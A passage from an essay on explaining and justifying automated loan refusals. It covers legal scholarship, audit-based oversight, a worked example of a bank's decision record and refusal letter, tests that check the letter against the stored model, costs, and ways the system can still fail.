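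*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". It compares a lender to a judge, who is expected to give reasons based on facts and law, not to describe the neurons that fired during a trial. A judge also cannot justify a ruling just by reporting that an expert decided the matter, and a bank that buys a credit score should likewise have to give its own reasons.

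Górski also shows how technical information can mislead. Before the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, courts in Amsterdam and Austria had only required companies to disclose the weights that applied across all cases. For example, income might have half the weight overall even though credit history decided a particular person's case.

A justification would set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and the argument that connects them to the result. One starting point is Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to assess relevant and accurate information about a consumer's income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances", as far as this is necessary and proportionate. A lender that uses age would have to explain how age fits that description. According to Górski, Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a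 justification for automated decisions.

A lender could refuse someone because of a score and find a respectable reason afterwards. Górski's comparison with judges does not remove this danger. A judge's real motives may also differ from the published reasons, but a higher court can test whether those reasons support the ruling, and a rejected borrower rarely has a comparable way to challenge the lender's reasons. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, with logical rules to limit their mistakes, but this would make respectable reasons even easier to produce.

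The best safeguard is to require a technical explanation as well. Górski's reading of the law includes both, despite the paper's title. If both were required, the bank could justify a refusal only with factors that its records show it used. The documentation that Selbst and Barocas wanted also helps, because the bank would write it before an applicant applied and so could not tailor it to her.

### Should audits come first?

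Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy". As *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* summarises their argument, people often wish a decision had not happened more than they want it explained. They also seldom have the time or expertise to investigate a company. Edwards and Veale therefore looked to impact assessments and certification, which do not depend on each affected person acting.

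Explanations may even discourage complaints. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports a University College Dublin finding that explaining how the AI worked increased trust in AI-assisted court rulings and reduced people's intention to appeal. Fewer appeals would save trouble when rulings are right, but would also leave more wrong rulings uncorrected. The research concerned courts rather than lenders, and it measured people's intention to appeal rather than actual appeals.

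*An Uninterpretable Right* reaches the related conclusion that explanations can help auditors but are not a sufficient legal basis for holding companies to account. It proposes judging whether an explanation is legally adequate with a four-part "legitimacy bridge" that links transparency to justification.

Collective oversight has its own weaknesses. Auditors miss mistakes that only the applicant would recognise, and they cannot simply rely on the explanation methods that sceptics distrust. The BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, questions whether post-hoc explanations are reliable enough for formal assessments or consumer protection.

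Some authority also has to act. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many UK regulators deal with some of the harms from AI, but that none coordinates the work. The committee warned that these gaps would leave some people without redress.

Sceptics are right that letters to individuals cannot replace audits, but letters can prompt complaints that show authorities what to investigate, as the drivers' complaints did in the Uber case.

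### One refused loan, recorded once

The applicant from the opening example can show how a combined system might work. She is 32, earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her current account. Suppose she applies to a bank in the EU, where an employee reviews every score below the pass mark of 0.50 and can still approve the loan. She scores 0.35, and the employee confirms the refusal. She also has $12,000 in savings at another bank, but the model's inputs don't include these savings and the employee doesn't know about them.

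The bank records the following when it makes the decision:

- her data, with the source and date of each figure
- the model version, the pass mark and the comparison group for the explanation
- her score and the share of each input: −0.25 for the balance, +0.05 for income and −0.05 for age, from an average of 0.60
- the scores she would have had with other balances
- what the employee saw, what she decided and why
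- the bank's grounds for using each input, written before the application
- every message it sent to the applicant

The bank should not use an input unless someone can write down good grounds for using it. Age is the doubtful input here. The developer may be able to show that age improves predictions, but the bank's lawyers still have to decide whether the law allows the bank to use it.

Each reader then receives a different part of the record:

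| Reader | What they receive | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | A one-page letter, with her data attached | Correct the data, send new evidence, ask for a review or plan another application |
| Bank employee | Score and shares, the model's error rate for similar applicants, and a list of facts the model did not consider | Question the score and look for missing information |
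| Developer | Inputs without her name, the model version, test results and whether the employee overruled the score | Find faults that affect many applicants |
| Auditor | Records of accepted and refused applicants, the grounds for each input, and access to test the same model version | Compare groups and check the bank's explanations |
| Regulator | All of this on request, including trade secrets | Decide whether the bank broke the law |

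The bank could write to the applicant:

> We refused your application because you scored 0.35 and needed 0.50. Your current account balance of $4,000 lowered your score most. Your age lowered it slightly, and your income raised it. You would have reached 0.50 with a balance between $14,000 and $30,000 and nothing else changed. Our rules may change before you next apply. We use the balance because past borrowers with little money in their accounts missed more payments. An employee reviewed your application and found no other savings on file. If you have savings elsewhere, you can send us a statement and we will review the decision.

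The letter gives her a reason, a counterfactual and part of a justification, which the bank would have to complete by adding its grounds for using age. The sentence about other savings is probably the most useful to her, because it shows her what the bank missed. The employee should weigh the new statement herself rather than add $12,000 to the balance and run the model again, since the model was trained on current accounts and may not treat savings correctly.

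### Does the letter match the record?

Before it sends the letter, the bank can test each statement against the record and the stored model:

| Statement | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| She scored 0.35 | Run the stored model version on the stored data | 0.35 |
| Her balance lowered the score most | Give her the balances of people in the comparison group and average the scores, then do the same for age | 0.60 for balance, 0.40 for age |
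| A balance between $14,000 and $30,000 would have been enough | Run the model at many balances in that range | At least 0.50 every time |
| Past borrowers with little money missed more payments | Repeat the calculation on the bank's loan records | A higher rate of missed payments |
| The employee found no other savings on file | Compare the letter with the note she wrote at the time | The same reason |

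Software can run most of these tests on every letter. The tests would catch a false statement but not a misleading omission, so the bank also has to check the record for important entries that the letter leaves out. It could require staff to mention every input with a share of at least 0.05 in either direction, and any sensitive characteristic whatever its share. This rule would keep age in the letter, even though without its effect she would still have been refused, with a score of 0.40.

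A letter can pass both checks and still mislead its reader, so the bank should test it on people as well. It could ask a sample of customers whether the applicant would certainly get a loan if she applied again in two years with $14,000. The correct answer is no, and if many customers answer yes, the bank should rewrite the letter.

An independent auditor should repeat a random sample of these checks, because the bank has an interest in passing its own letters. The auditor needs the stored model to rerun the checks and cannot rely on the bank's list of results.

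### What would it cost?

For a model with three inputs, computing is a small part of the cost, and staff time is a larger part. Suppose a bank refuses 100,000 applications a year, and its staff check 2% of the letters by hand for 15 minutes each. That takes 500 hours, or about a third of one employee's working year. The bank also has to pay for the legal engineer, the software that links letters to records, and new tests whenever it changes the model.

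Costs rise with complexity, because a bank with 300 interacting inputs needs many more model runs to calculate and test the shares.

Keeping the record also creates a privacy risk, because the bank would hold detailed financial data, its employees' notes and old versions of its model in one place. It would need strict access controls and a date for deleting each record, although deleting a record too early could prevent the applicant from proving her case.

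### Where can the system still fail?

The bank may not have the record. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A bank that buys its scores, like the employer with the hiring tool, can run these tests only if its contract with the developer allows it.

A single record can also give the applicant, the employee and the auditor the same false reason if the explanation method assigns the wrong shares. Their agreement then makes that reason look more credible. The test with other people's balances would catch some of these errors in a simple model, but it is less reliable when inputs are closely related. Auditors should therefore test the model with a method the bank did not use.

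The employee's note is harder to check because she may have accepted the score in ten seconds and then written that she looked for other savings. The bank could log which documents she opened and for how long, or occasionally give staff test files with a wrong score to see whether they notice, but neither would prove why she refused this applicant.

The bank might also use a language model to put the letters in plainer words. A small change in wording, such as "you need $14,000 to get a loan", would turn a statement about one past decision into a promise. The checks therefore have to cover the final letter, not just the draft the software produced from the record.
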